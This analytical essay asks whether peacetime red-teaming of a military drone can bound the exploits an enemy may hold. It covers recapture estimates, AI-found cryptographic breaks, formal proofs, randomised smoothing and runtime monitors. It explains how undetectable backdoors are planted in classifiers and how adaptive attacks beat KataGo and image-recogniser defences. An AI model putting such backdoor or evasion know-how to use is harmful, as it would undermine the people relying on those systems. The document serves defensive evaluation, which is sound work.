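Ecologists have a method for counting fish in a lake that testers can apply to flaws. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake. This is called capture–recapture. With two red teams that find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws and have $m$ of them in common, the estimated total is

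$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 50, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 100. The teams have found 70 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. This estimate could be very useful to an army, because the count of 70 alone doesn't show how many flaws are left.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that each flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the drone also has 1,000 flaws that involve infrared light, which its camera detects but neither team thought to use. The teams would still find 40 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common, so the estimate would still be 100. An enemy who tries infrared light could find some of the other 1,000, so the estimate is not an upper limit on what that enemy might find.

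Shared tools cause a similar problem. If both teams run the same scanning program and report the same 40 flaws, the formula gives a total of 40, with none left to find. The overlap is useful evidence about what an enemy with that program would find, but weak evidence about an enemy with a different approach. Choosing teams with very different methods helps, though it makes the estimate less stable. If the teams that found 40 and 50 flaws had only one in common, the estimated total would be 2,000, and if they had none in common, the formula would give no estimate.

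### Saving an exploit for a war

Axelrod (1979), *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, gives a reason to doubt that an enemy's exploit would eventually show up in peacetime. A state that has cracked a code, placed a spy or built a new weapon usually risks revealing that advantage when it uses it to surprise an opponent. Axelrod models when a rational actor should take that risk and when it should save the means of surprise for a more important event later.

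A simpler calculation than Axelrod's shows when an exploit is worth saving for a war. Assume that using an exploit once reveals it, that there is a 20% chance of war in five years' time, and that 5.7% of exploits stop being secret each year. About 75% stay secret for five years, so the exploit has about a 15% chance of being both needed and still secret. Saving it is worthwhile if it would be more than about seven times as valuable in the war as it is today. An exploit that disables an army's drones would easily meet that condition. But if exploits last only a year on average, as Brown suggests, the exploit would have to be more than 700 times as valuable in the war.

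A state can also replace exploits that expire. A later RAND report estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working would cost $125 million to $375 million over five years. The range reflects uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons are. If the programme keeps exactly five, that is $5 million to $15 million per cyber weapon per year. The report also found that minor software updates, which can disable an exploit, arrive every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems. If a weapon system's software is updated as rarely as an industrial controller's, an exploit against it might last longer than one against a phone.

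Governments have a similar choice about flaws in civilian software. In the United States, agencies follow a process to decide whether to tell software makers about flaws they hold. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that even agencies acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose flaws if rediscovery is rare enough and the flaws last long enough.

Seeing no exploit used in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Suppose an enemy with an exploit would keep it hidden throughout peacetime with 95% probability, while an enemy without one has nothing to reveal. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95, so an army that started at even odds would lower its estimate that the enemy has an exploit only from 50% to 48.7%. Ten years without seeing an exploit may be no stronger evidence than one year, because a single decision to wait could explain all ten.

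Axelrod concludes that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. Their predictions rest mostly on low-stakes encounters, in which a rational opponent has the least reason to reveal a surprise. Likewise, an adversary has little reason to reveal an exploit against a drone on routine border patrols, so many uneventful patrols may create false confidence about how the drone would perform in a war.

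### When more searching helps the defender

Anderson's model makes defence look almost hopeless, but part of that comes from the inputs. Brian gets through only 1% of the bugs in a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examine what happens when both sides search much harder. They measure effort in units that each find one flaw on average, so the attacker's expected stock is

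$$\min(N,A)\cdot\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}.$$

If both sides make the same effort against a system with ten flaws, the stock of flaws known only to the attacker rises to 2.5 on average when each side has found five. It then falls to zero by the time the defender has found all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because increasing effort favours offence first and then defence.

The earlier formula behaves similarly. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, $\lambda$ is one in a million, and the testers always search 100 times as long as the enemy. The enemy's chance of holding an unfixed flaw is about 9% after 10,000 hours of testing, 60% after 100,000 and 97% after a million, but falls to 0.4% after 10 million. An army early in this range would become more vulnerable as both sides searched longer, but could still end up safer by continuing.

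Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that the later fall in the attacker's chances is likely if a defender can fully cover every route of attack and if full coverage of a route defeats an attack there. They doubt that a ship could achieve this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. In their software model, they also assume that no new flaws appear during the search. These conditions may roughly hold for a while for the drone's radio or operating system, since the code is finite and engineers can repair it. The recogniser is harder to cover because its routes of attack include every way of arranging the scene in front of the camera, and no realistic amount of testing will cover them all. Heldt and colleagues also found that stopping one exploit sometimes left another working, so repairs don't always work as the model assumes.

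Defenders can also remove many flaws with one change. Anderson notes that if half of the security-critical bugs were stack overflows, a common memory error, a new compiler (the program that translates source code for the machine) might eliminate them all. In the worked example with a million hours of testing, halving the number of flaws would reduce the enemy's chance only from 97% to 84%, because 500 flaws would remain. To reach 5% without more testing, such changes would have to remove about 986 of the 1,000 flaws. Ablon's data also suggest that attackers adapt. After software makers introduced new protections around 2007, the BUSBY group shifted to exploiting a different type of memory overflow.

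Anderson's other solution is to make the security-critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. He thought this was unlikely for commercial platforms, whose owners need to keep outside developers happy. An army buying a drone has different priorities and could require this, perhaps along with a proof that the small part behaves correctly.

A defender doesn't need to find every flaw to be better off. In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects the saying that attackers need one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect, and argues that defenders are winning if an attack costs more than it is worth. Defenders can divide a system so that an attacker has to combine several flaws, limit what each flaw gives access to, and watch for intruders, who then have to avoid making mistakes. Requiring several flaws matters most when flaws are already scarce.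 An enemy with a 90% chance of holding a flaw in each of two independent systems has an 81% chance of holding both, but if the chance is 20% for each, the chance of holding both is only 4%.

This is good advice for an army, but a wartime enemy may value success far more than a criminal values stolen data, and may not mind being detected once the attack has worked. Gaynor acknowledges that a defence planned for amateurs will do badly against the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Gaynor also says developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, and recommends red-teaming to test them.

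### Faster searching with AI

AI gives both sides many more hours of search. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every piece of software the company had pointed it at. If AI speeds up the testers and the enemy equally, the effect depends on how many hours of search they start with. In the example with a 100-to-1 ratio, a tenfold speed-up raises the enemy's chance from 60% to 97% if the testers start at 100,000 hours, but lowers it from 97% to 0.4% if they start at a million.

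Attackers and defenders might also find more of the same flaws if they use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools could increase this overlap, which would favour the defender. They consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but in the long run they expect defenders to gain decisively if their tools can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear.

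Defenders get that gain only if they fix the flaws they find. Anderson joked that Brian would send Microsoft so many bug reports that the company would start ignoring them. By 2026, Anthropic reported that language models were finding so many bugs that people struggled to check and repair them. If the testers in the worked example can still fix only what a million hours of searching finds, while AI makes the enemy's search ten times as fast, the enemy's expected stock of flaws rises from 3.7 to 35.

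AI can speed up the search for flaws, and it can also find flaws that earlier searchers had little chance of finding, as the civilian case of HAWK showed. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to verify who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. After 18 months of evaluation, the US standards agency, NIST, picked it as one of nine candidates for the third round of a competition, according to *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. In all, HAWK survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

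Claude Mythos Preview then found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. It worked with one Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this area of cryptography and mostly advised it on managing the project. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and nobody had yet deployed the scheme. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their candidate on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

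Human experts had come close to finding the new attack. HAWK's security rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice could halve the scheme's security, measured in bits. They left open whether an attacker could find such a symmetry efficiently. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in their paper on the new attack, showed how to do so. The experts had known what a serious weakness would look like, but they had not found it in two years of review.

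Anthropic's work on another cipher shows how misleading an unsuccessful search can be. The company used the same model to try to improve the best attacks on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs found nothing, and the model's output attributed this to AES being the most-studied cipher of its kind, with no easy weaknesses left. A researcher then prompted the model to look for new ideas instead of simple attacks, and within days it found an attack on the weakened version 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The full cipher remained secure. If the search had stopped after the first runs, the record would have shown only that a very capable model had failed to find a better attack.

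This kind of reversal can happen without AI. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate in the competition for quantum-resistant standards, which researchers completely broke in an hour on a laptop. Whoever finds a new method, the hours others spent with older methods turn out to be poor evidence of what it can do. An army that used the formula $S \le rA$ to bound the enemy's stock would face the same problem, because it would have measured $r$ with the older methods.

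HAWK also shows how defenders can benefit from a better search. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world is still choosing its new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they could withdraw the scheme before anyone depended on it. They had published the design so outsiders would attack it and report what they found. An army keeps its drone's design secret, so fewer friendly searchers can examine it, and an enemy who made a similar discovery would have every reason not to report it.

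## What proofs can rule out

A correct proof covers every input in a stated set, including those that no tester tried, so an enemy cannot find an exception within that set, however skilled or persistent. Testing gives no such guarantee, and with HAWK a better search method found what years of testing had missed. Proofs are the best reply to the claim that peacetime work cannot bound undisclosed exploits, because they can show that some kinds of exploit do not exist.

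Suppose each radio message to the drone begins with a four-byte number giving its length, and the drone copies the message into a 256-byte space. A longer message would overwrite neighbouring memory, which is a common way for intruders to take control. The length can take about 4.3 billion values, and testers might try a million of them. But if the program rejects every length above 256 before it copies anything, a few lines of reasoning are enough to prove that no message can overflow the space.

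### Proofs about software

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to whole programs. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must or must not do, and then prove that the program meets it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes several ways to do this. In model checking, a tool checks every state of a finite model of the system. In theorem proving, engineers use software to build a step-by-step proof.

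Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. The operating-system kernel seL4, a core program that controls access to memory and hardware, has 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

Such proofs now take much less work because of AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes joint work with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to check for crashes. These tests cover only the inputs tried. For 239 of them, Claude wrote proofs that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without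 a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A proof checker called Rocq confirmed the proofs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

The Russian technology news site OpenNET reported in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed. Some had gone undetected for years, so the project is also evidence of how much heavy random testing can miss.

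An army could reasonably demand proofs like these for the drone's radio and ground station, where ordinary software flaws may be the biggest danger. The proofs would rule out whole classes of exploit, whether or not an enemy had already found one.

They would not remove every exploit in that software, though. The proofs for the 123 libraries assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing still meets the specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore suggests dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and naming the proved properties instead.

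The bugs that remain in a program with proofs of correctness tend to be outside what was proved, as a test of the file-compression program lean-zip shows. According to jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The testers, who used Claude and a fuzzing tool, found two bugs outside the proofs. One was in the unproved code that opens archive files. That code read a size from an untrusted file and reserved that much memory without checking the size, as kirancodes.me explains. The other was in the runtime, the supporting code that every proof in that programming language assumes is correct.

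Engineers can reduce what they have to take on trust. The proofs for the 123 libraries cover compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) announced a proof of the same general type for a complete program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. But somebody still has to check that the processor model matches the real processor and that the specification matches what the users want. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs take little effort to produce.

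A specification for the drone could easily be too weak. Engineers might prove that it never attacks a vehicle it has labelled "ambulance". The proof would be correct, but the drone could still destroy an ambulance it had labelled "tank".

### Proofs about neural networks

To rule out that mistake, the engineers would need a specification that says which arrangements of pixels show a tank. Nobody can write one, which is why the developers trained a model. Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that the label stays the same if no pixel of a particular picture changes by more than a small amount $\epsilon$.

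A common method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take. If a pixel can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and the next unit doubles it, that unit's value lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The method continues to the last layer, and if the lowest possible score for "tank" is above the highest possible score for every other label, it has proved that the network labels all the altered pictures "tank".

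The ranges become too wide. For example, two units that always have equal values differ by zero, but giving each a separate range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows a difference of up to 0.4. Tools reduce this problem by tracking some links between units and by splitting hard problems into cases, such as whether a certain unit is on or off. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce about a billion.

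Verification tools compete each year on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on 25 benchmarks, each with at most six hours of total running time. The benchmarks include small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 units and five inputs, and VGG-16, an image recogniser with about 138 million parameters. The tools can therefore handle large networks, but only for very restricted questions. For colour photographs, published proofs typically cover changes of at most a few steps to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural-network verification an open problem.

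### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives up some certainty to work on a model of any size. The drone would make many copies of each picture, add random noise to every copy, and choose the label its model gives most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved how far an attacker can then change the picture without changing the answer.

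Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Let $p_A$ be a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ an upper limit on the probability for the runner-up. The label cannot change if the attacker moves the picture by less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

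The formula works because moving a picture also moves its cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is small compared with $\sigma$. After a move of distance $d$, the leading label's probability is at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-d/\sigma)$, and the runner-up's is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+d/\sigma)$. These bounds are equal when $d = R$.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise is 0.5, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, then $R$ is about 1.16. Testers can establish $p_A$ with the same reasoning they use for a run of passed trials. If 688 noisy copies in a row get the same label, they can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. Here the enemy cannot undermine the statistics by choosing different conditions, because the defender generates the noise.

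A radius of 1.16 is small, however. A standard picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each one by only 0.003, less than one step out of 255. If the enemy puts a sticker on a tank, and the sticker covers 1% of the picture and changes each colour value there by 0.5, the distance is about 19. A radius that large, with $p_A$ still at 0.99, would require noise over eight times the full range from black to white, and no recogniser could make out a tank through that.

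On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the 2019 paper's method guaranteed a correct label for 49% of test pictures against changes of up to 0.5. Later versions of the method guarantee more pictures, but a radius of 0.5 is still far too small to cover the sticker. Other researchers have developed guarantees against patches of limited size, which would suit some stickers better. These guarantees would not apply if a crew repainted the whole tank or hung netting over it, since that changes most of the pixels and the outline.

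None of these guarantees ensures that the original label was right. If the drone's model labels an ordinary picture of a tank as a bus, smoothing may guarantee that it also labels slightly altered versions of that picture as a bus.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Proofs can also show that the attacker has the advantage. Suppose the army hires a contractor to train the drone's recogniser, and the contractor secretly works for the enemy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that such a contractor can plant a backdoor that the army has no practical way to detect. Anyone who holds the backdoor's secret key can make the recogniser give the wrong answer on any input by changing that input slightly.

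Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The contractor adds a hidden check that treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model's answer. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so no feasible number of trials will find one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same unproven assumption.

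An inspector with white-box access might still notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide. A painted trigger would also be awkward, because the enemy would have to get a precise digital pattern through a camera in changing light, although the researchers note that error-correcting codes can make the trigger less fragile. The construction seems better suited to data that an enemy can send directly, such as a radio message.

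The second construction is undetectable even to an inspector who sees every parameter and all the training data. It works for random Fourier features, a method that builds a network with one hidden layer by choosing that layer's parameters at random and training only the output layer. The contractor follows the method but draws the random numbers from a rigged source. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly drawn ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar construction, based on a different assumption, works for a simple type of network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero.

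Those models are much simpler than a modern image recogniser, whose developers keep adjusting all its layers after the random start. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of the second type would survive those adjustments. Their result therefore shows that an army can't assume white-box inspection of the drone's model will succeed, but not that it must fail.

Undetectable backdoors also limit what verification can achieve. An efficient verifier that never certifies a model with this kind of hidden weakness must reject the backdoored model. Since no efficient procedure can tell that model from the honest one, the verifier must nearly always reject the honest one as well.

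Smoothing avoids this problem by replacing the model's answer with an average of its answers to nearby inputs, made by adding random noise, without requiring anyone to judge the model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. A contractor who knows how much noise the army will add can design a trigger that makes a larger change.

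Later work removes some backdoors of any size without detecting them. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use the structure of the correct answers instead of the structure of the model. If the correct answer $f$ is a linear function, then

$$f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$$

for any $r$. The user picks $r$ at random and never shows the model the suspicious input $x$, so the trigger has no effect. The method needs correct answers that follow a simple rule, such as a linear function or a polynomial, and nobody knows of one for recognising tanks in photographs.

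Defenders are in a better position if the attacker can only poison the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a defender with white-box access can then reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor, using no more labelled examples than the attacker used. This is possible because if training taught the model the rule from those examples, the defender can run the same training again. But the examples must include inputs that trigger the backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that white-box access doesn't supply them, and an army in peacetime probably has none. The theorem also excludes attackers who change the parameters directly or rig the random numbers, as Goldwasser's contractor does. Controlling who trains the model and having the army supply the random numbers may therefore be more useful than inspecting the finished model.

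### Limiting what the drone can do

An army can sometimes limit the damage from exploits without knowing how many there are. It can put a program called a monitor between the recogniser and the drone's motors and weapon. The recogniser proposes an action, and the monitor either allows it or substitutes a safe one, such as stopping. Engineers can write the monitor by hand and keep it short enough to verify. Their proof assumes nothing about what the recogniser will propose, so it covers every exploit against the recogniser, even an undetectable backdoor.

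For example, the monitor can keep the drone inside a permitted area. Suppose the drone flies at up to 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and measures its position to within 10 metres. The monitor checks this measurement ten times a second. The drone can travel 2 metres between checks and then needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers braking whenever the measured position is within $2 + 40 + 10 = 52$ metres of the boundary, the drone cannot cross it.

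This bounds a harm that an undisclosed exploit could otherwise cause. It still depends on assumptions about hardware: the brakes must work in a strong wind, the recogniser must have no other route to the motors, and the position error must stay below 10 metres. False satellite signals could push the error past that limit, so the monitor would need another way to check its position. But engineers can measure braking distances and trace wires, which is much easier than finding out what an enemy has discovered in secret.

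A military test is part of the evidence for separating critical software from the rest. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, which the Department of Defense's guidebook lists as a resource on formal verification, engineers put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave a red team control of the computer that ran its camera. The red team could not reach the flight controls from that computer.

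A monitor can enforce other limits that depend on things it can measure reliably. It can forbid firing outside the permitted area, after a set time or without a human's authorisation, and it can cap the number of shots. If each drone may fire twice per mission, a recogniser under the enemy's control can cause at most two wrongful attacks per drone. Across 500 identical drones, that could still mean up to 1,000 wrongful attacks, because one exploit may work on all of them.

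The monitor cannot correct the recogniser's failure to spot a disguised tank. It can veto an attack, but to order the right one it would have to identify the tank, which would require a recogniser of its own with the same weaknesses. It also can't reliably save an ambulance inside the permitted area if the recogniser has labelled it a tank and the attack breaks no other rule. A human who must approve each shot might notice the mistake, but that depends on the person and the picture they see, and no proof about the monitor covers it.

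The safe action can also help the enemy. Landing is usually a good response to a fault in peacetime, but in war it takes the drone out of the fight. If the monitor lands the drone whenever the drone's position becomes uncertain, an enemy with a jammer may be able to ground every drone on the road and drive its tanks past them.

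## What experiments with adaptive attackers show

Proofs can cover the drone's radio, its software and the limits on its movements, but they reveal little about how easily an enemy could fool its recogniser. Evidence on that has to come from experiments. In the most useful ones, an adaptive attacker has time to study a system that did well on its makers' tests.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

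In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a program published in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program looks ahead from the most promising moves. Researchers measure this look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

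Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It started with random play and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions and moving on to strong ones. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it could not see the network's parameters. An enemy who captured a drone and could run its model without reading the parameters would have similar access.

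The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in a rematch. A tester who stopped there could have reported finding one flaw and fixing it.

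Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of what KataGo's training took. A hundred such processors could do it in just over three weeks.

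Human amateurs can beat this attacker because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting KataGo's flaw. Matches against strong opponents were therefore a poor way to find the flaw. KataGo's website now lists over two million rating games, all between KataGo networks. The program's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, said that rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it gets too little practice with them. The attacker makes rings common, though they are rare in the test games.

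KataGo's estimates gave no useful warning either. It typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. A drone's confidence score could mislead its operator in the same way.

The attacker did poorly against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People did better with the same idea. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without any computer help. Other people used the ring attack to beat several more programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Most of the effort went into finding the flaw. Likewise, an enemy might need a computing centre to discover a weakness in the drone, but its tank crews might need only paint and a page of instructions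 to exploit it.

### Retraining against a known attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker's results steadily worsened until it won none of 50 games against a retrained version. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days, it won 47% of 400 games against the same retrained version at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

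The defender in this case knew what kind of attack to expect. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied whether a more determined defense would do better in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They first attacked newer versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. The original attacker won no games against these versions, but further training brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computing as it took to train the defended version.

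Another attack did not involve rings. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking stones back. According to the developer, this arrangement of stones is common in ordinary games and usually harmless, because the rule almost never matters. The network probably learned to ignore the rule, even in the one situation where the rule decides the game.

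Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker until its results stopped improving and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo was losing only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attacks it had trained against. They tested KataGo against the attacker from the final round and against a new one that had not been trained against the intermediate versions.

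| KataGo version | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First ring attacker | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| Original | First ring attacker | 10 million | 72% | 14% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone attacker | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
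| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |

The retraining made KataGo harder to beat. The fresh attacker won most games when KataGo looked ahead only a little, but almost none when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and further training had stopped improving the attacker. A red team with that result might have certified KataGo as safe at 4,096 visits or more. Yet the attacker from the final round won 42% of games when KataGo used 16 times as many visits.

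The attackers trained in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly against their opponents, which could also have misled a defender into thinking the defence was working. The attacker from the final round beat those same opponents. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck during training.

In the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. For an army, this suggests that a red team's ability to find new attacks may limit progress more than the engineers' ability to repair the model.

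Some people suspected that the problem came from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, a design that can directly relate distant parts of the board. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536. The original ring attacker, built to beat KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits without retraining.

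*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported more promising results from a network that combined the two types. In 720 games, each starting from one of 24 openings that contained rings, the original ring attacker succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70% against a conventional network. This attacker had not trained against the mixed network, so the test measured resistance to a known attack. KataGo had also acquired such resistance before new variants of the attack beat it.

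The KataGo project began switching its training run to transformers in August 2026. According to the project's log, they are stronger and more efficient, but that does not show whether they can resist a new attacker.

KataGo's developer suggests that repairs keep falling short because rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in the groups fighting around them, which produces an enormous number of combinations. Practice with some does not teach the network to handle the rest. Each attacker finds one or two weaknesses and keeps using them, leaving many others undiscovered. In terms of Anderson's model of bug-hunting, the number of bugs, $N$, is very large, and a handful of repairs hardly reduces it.

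### Defences for image recognisers

Image recognition is closer to the drone's task, and researchers have been testing its defences for longer. The usual white-box attack calculates which direction to change each pixel in to make the correct label less likely (together, these directions are called the gradient). It then changes all the pixels slightly in those directions and repeats the process many times.

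*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that were supposed to resist white-box attacks, all accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by processing the picture in abrupt steps or changing it at random. Standard attacks then failed to find pictures that would fool the model, although such pictures still existed.

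The three researchers worked around this by calculating the gradient through a smooth approximation of the abrupt steps and averaging over the random changes. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Four of the defences, used on their own, left the model with 0% accuracy on the altered pictures.

The same work describes a check for faulty attacks. An attacker who may change a picture without limit could replace a tank with a bus, so every recogniser should fail. An attack that does not succeed under those conditions is faulty. Before a red team reports that the drone resisted its attack, it should show that the attack succeeds once the limits are removed, much like running a positive control.

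By 2020 researchers were testing nearly all new defences against attacks meant to be adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past every one, though they didn't always reduce accuracy to zero. They used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original evaluations. Many of the original teams had reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own. All but one of the teams acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

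Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. But they chose them before knowing the outcomes, and reviewers had judged all 13 sound. If a drone's manufacturer reports that its model survived adaptive attacks, the army should ask who designed the attacks and whether anyone outside the company has tried to attack the model.

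Defences have improved since 2018, when the best of the nine defences kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, against an attacker who could change each colour value by about 8 steps out of 255. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten published models with accuracies from 43% to 71% under the same limit. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different attacks. The best model still mislabels almost three pictures in ten, under changes far smaller than those a coat of paint would make.

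This progress came mainly from adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that this method becomes expensive for large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other kinds of alteration. A drone trained to resist faint noise may therefore still fail when a sticker is in view.

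AI could make it take less effort to attack these defences. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective. They had AI agents attack 51 real implementations of defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. One agent broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the real ones, while another broke 54% and 21%. Those results are from March 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since.

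The same pattern holds for language models. In 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, cited in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), attackers who knew the defences could bypass most of them.

### Patches, backdoors and a cardboard box

An attacker who alters a stored picture does not have to print a pattern and get it in front of a camera. Braunegg and colleagues tested printed patterns in *APRICOT* (2020), a collection of over 1,000 photographs of patches in public places. They designed the patches to make a detector report objects that were not there. It was hard to make a patch work reliably across different distances, angles and lighting, but some patches fooled the detector they were designed for, and a few fooled others.

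Du and colleagues ran a test closer to the drone's situation in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022). They placed printed patches on or near cars and photographed the cars from above. The patches made the detector considerably worse at finding the cars, though lighting, weather and distance can interfere with such an attack.

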